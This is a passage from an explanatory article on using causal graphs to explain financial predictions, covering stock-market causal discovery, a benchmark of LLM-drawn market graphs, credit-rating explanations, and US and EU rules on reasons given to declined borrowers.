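Investors might like a similar explanation for a forecast, for example that property developers' shares fell because bank shares did. In *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for causal graphs that allows feedback loops and any pattern of connections between latent and measured variables. The method assumes that effects are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. They applied it to the shares of 14 large Hong Kong companies over 1,331 trading days between 2000 and 2005.

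The method found two latent variables and 19,008 graphs that fit the data equally well. Twenty arrows appear in every graph, and another 14 appear in only some. Data from more trading days would not narrow down the set of graphs, so only the 20 shared arrows are worth reporting as findings.

Some of the pattern makes sense. HSBC and Hang Seng Bank affect each other and nine other variables, and nothing else affects them. Cheung Kong, a property company, has ten arrows pointing in and one pointing out. In the detailed analysis, Dai and colleagues describe only one latent variable as seeming interpretable. HSBC affects it, and it affects Cheung Kong, Hutchison and Swire Pacific. Dai and colleagues point out that Cheung Kong and Hutchison were core holdings of the same group, but that doesn't explain the arrow to Swire Pacific.

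Researchers set the hidden causes in the light tunnel by hand, but nobody can do that in a market, so nobody can check whether the stock graphs are correct. The method's error rate in simulations is a reason for caution. In graphs of 13 variables with an average of three arrows into each, or about 39 in all, it made between 33 and 36 errors on average, depending on the number of latent variables. It still did better than the competing methods on such dense graphs. Dai and colleagues present the algorithm mainly as a proof of concept, and they did not use the stock graphs to forecast anything.

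Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, used forecasts to judge graphs that can't be checked directly. Their benchmark, LUCID, contains 937 news events from 2018 to 2025 and 20 market indicators, such as the gold price and the shares of energy companies. A language model reads about an event, sees the indicators for the previous 63 trading days, and draws a graph of how the event will spread through the market. (The indicators are all measured. "Latent structure" here means hidden relations between them, not latent variables.)

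A different language model then forecasts the indicators over the next 7 or 15 days, once from the price history alone and once with the graph added. It sees the indicators only as numbered items, so it can't simply draw on what it knows about gold or oil. If the graph captures something useful, the errors should fall. The table shows how much they changed:

| Source of the graphs | Average forecasting error | Error in the distribution of returns |
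|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3.95% | −2.40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.86% | +6.12% |
| Qwen3 8B | +3.90% | +3.34% |
| Qwen3 32B | +3.32% | +0.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.51% | +3.65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.72% | +6.89% |
| Statistical reference graphs | −13.56% | −4.72% |

No language model's graphs improved both measures. The smallest increases, 0.86% and 0.10%, are within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B's average error was lower with its graphs than with shuffled graphs or graphs drawn for other events, so its graphs contained some real information.

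The last row shows that the forecasting model can benefit from a good graph, so the poor results are not entirely due to that model. But the reference graphs are an unfairly high standard, because Zheng and colleagues built them partly from how the market moved on the first day after each event. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, and stronger models may do better.

Some of the explanations attached to the graphs were poor for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. Llama 3.1 8B reused exactly the same wording for 58% of its explanations of an event's direct effects. For one event, it wrote that the dollar would strengthen as investors looked for safety, but it marked the arrow to the dollar as negative, so the sentence would mislead readers about the direction in the graph.

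Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a graph could improve forecasts without accurately describing the market. LUCID also does not show whether a language model follows its own graph when forecasting, because different models produce the graphs and make the forecasts.

### Explaining a credit rating

Takahashi and colleagues used data on 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank to explain a model that predicts credit ratings. They grouped the ratings into high and low and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on five features: industry, capital stock, number of employees, annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. They do not report its accuracy. They then used a causal discovery algorithm to estimate the causal effects among the features, assuming that industry affects the other four and nothing affects industry.

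One of their explanation scores, sufficiency, is for companies with a low predicted rating. It is the probability that raising a feature from $x'$ to $x$ would have produced a high one:

$$\text{Suf}(x, x') = P\big(\hat Y_{X = x} = \text{high} \,\big|\, X = x',\ \hat Y = \text{low}\big)$$

A change to one feature spreads to others along the graph. For example, more capital leads to higher sales, and both can affect the predicted rating. Industry ranked as the most important feature overall because changing it would change all the others.

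The result for industry could correctly describe how predictions would change if companies changed, but it does not show how much the random forest relies on the industry entry itself. It is also of little use to a company, which can't easily change industries, and industries have no natural order in which one could be "higher" than another. The arrow from capital stock to total liabilities and equity is also questionable. Takahashi and colleagues support it by noting that the total is the sum of debt and equity, but capital is part of that total by definition, so the arrow reflects arithmetic more than cause and effect.

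Takahashi and colleagues could check the scores only on artificial data, where they knew the true graph. When the data suited the causal discovery algorithm, the average error in their overall importance scores was 0.003, compared with 0.171 without a graph. When the noise was normally distributed, which violates the algorithm's assumptions, the error rose to 0.361, compared with 0.191 without a graph. So a badly estimated graph can make an explanation worse than using no graph. They had no true graph for the bank's customers and relied on agreement with business knowledge.

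A more direct test would be to overwrite one latent variable inside a lending or trading model and check whether downstream variables change as the graph implies. No published lending or trading model appears to have been tested this way. *FinInvest-GTCN* comes closest by removing one factor at a time, but this tests only each factor's effect on the forecast, not the graph's causal links between factors.

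### What lenders have to tell declined borrowers

To correct a mistake in the record or challenge an unfair rule, a declined borrower needs the lender's actual reasons, which may differ from advice on how to qualify next time. U.S. and EU law mainly concerns the actual reasons.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a declined applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, when a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

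The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. If an applicant gets 20 points for income, where the average is 35, and 10 points for existing debts, where the average is 15, income comes first because its shortfall is 15 points, compared with 5 for debts. For a score that simply adds up points, these shortfalls are the marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, so the American rule fits explanations that are true to the model.

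A causal graph of the world could lead to a different answer. If the applicant's income is low because their industry is shrinking, a causal explanation would attribute the result mostly to the industry. But if the scoring system does not use industry, the lender is not allowed to give it as a reason, even if it is true.

If a lender cited a latent variable such as "low financial resilience", the applicant would also be unable to check it against any record, because the lender's own encoder would have estimated it. The commentary does not discuss this case. A cautious lender would probably trace the estimate back to the entries that lowered it, such as missed payments.

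European rules are less specific about the form of the reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. It suggested that saying how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but held that merely providing a complex formula is not.

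The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for consumer loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a person to review the assessment and for a clear explanation of it, including its logic and effect on the decision. The EU's AI Act contains a similar right for high-risk systems, including credit scoring of individuals, where other EU law does not already provide one.

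A causal graph of the world would not meet these requirements by itself in either place, because it describes borrowers and the economy, not how the lender makes decisions. A lender could meet them without any causal graph by reporting which entries lowered the score and what score other values would have produced. If the lender built the graph into the predictor, the explanation could include it, along with anything else that affects the score. A reliable graph of the world would still help with advice on how to qualify next time.

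### The studies and the four premises

In this table, "built in" means the design guarantees the premise. "Measured" means the graph's variables come directly from records or market data, so there is little doubt that their names are correct.

| Study | 1. True variables and graph | 2. Correct names | 3. Only the named variables matter | 4. Computed along the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Compared with medical literature | Measured | Mostly built in, but missing values may leak information | No, for paths between inputs |
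| Han and colleagues | Checked for fit with records | Measured | No, the agent also uses other documents | Untested |
| *CARE-ECG* | Assumed | Assumed | Untested | Built in for the network, untested for the written answer |
| *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* | Two methods disagreed on 9 of 22 directions | Measured | Untested | Untested |
| Dai and colleagues | Narrowed to 19,008 graphs | One of two latent variables seemed interpretable | No prediction | No prediction |
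| Zheng and colleagues | Tested indirectly, with mostly poor results | Measured | Untested | Untested |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Tested on artificial data only | Measured | Built in | No, the forest uses all five features directly |
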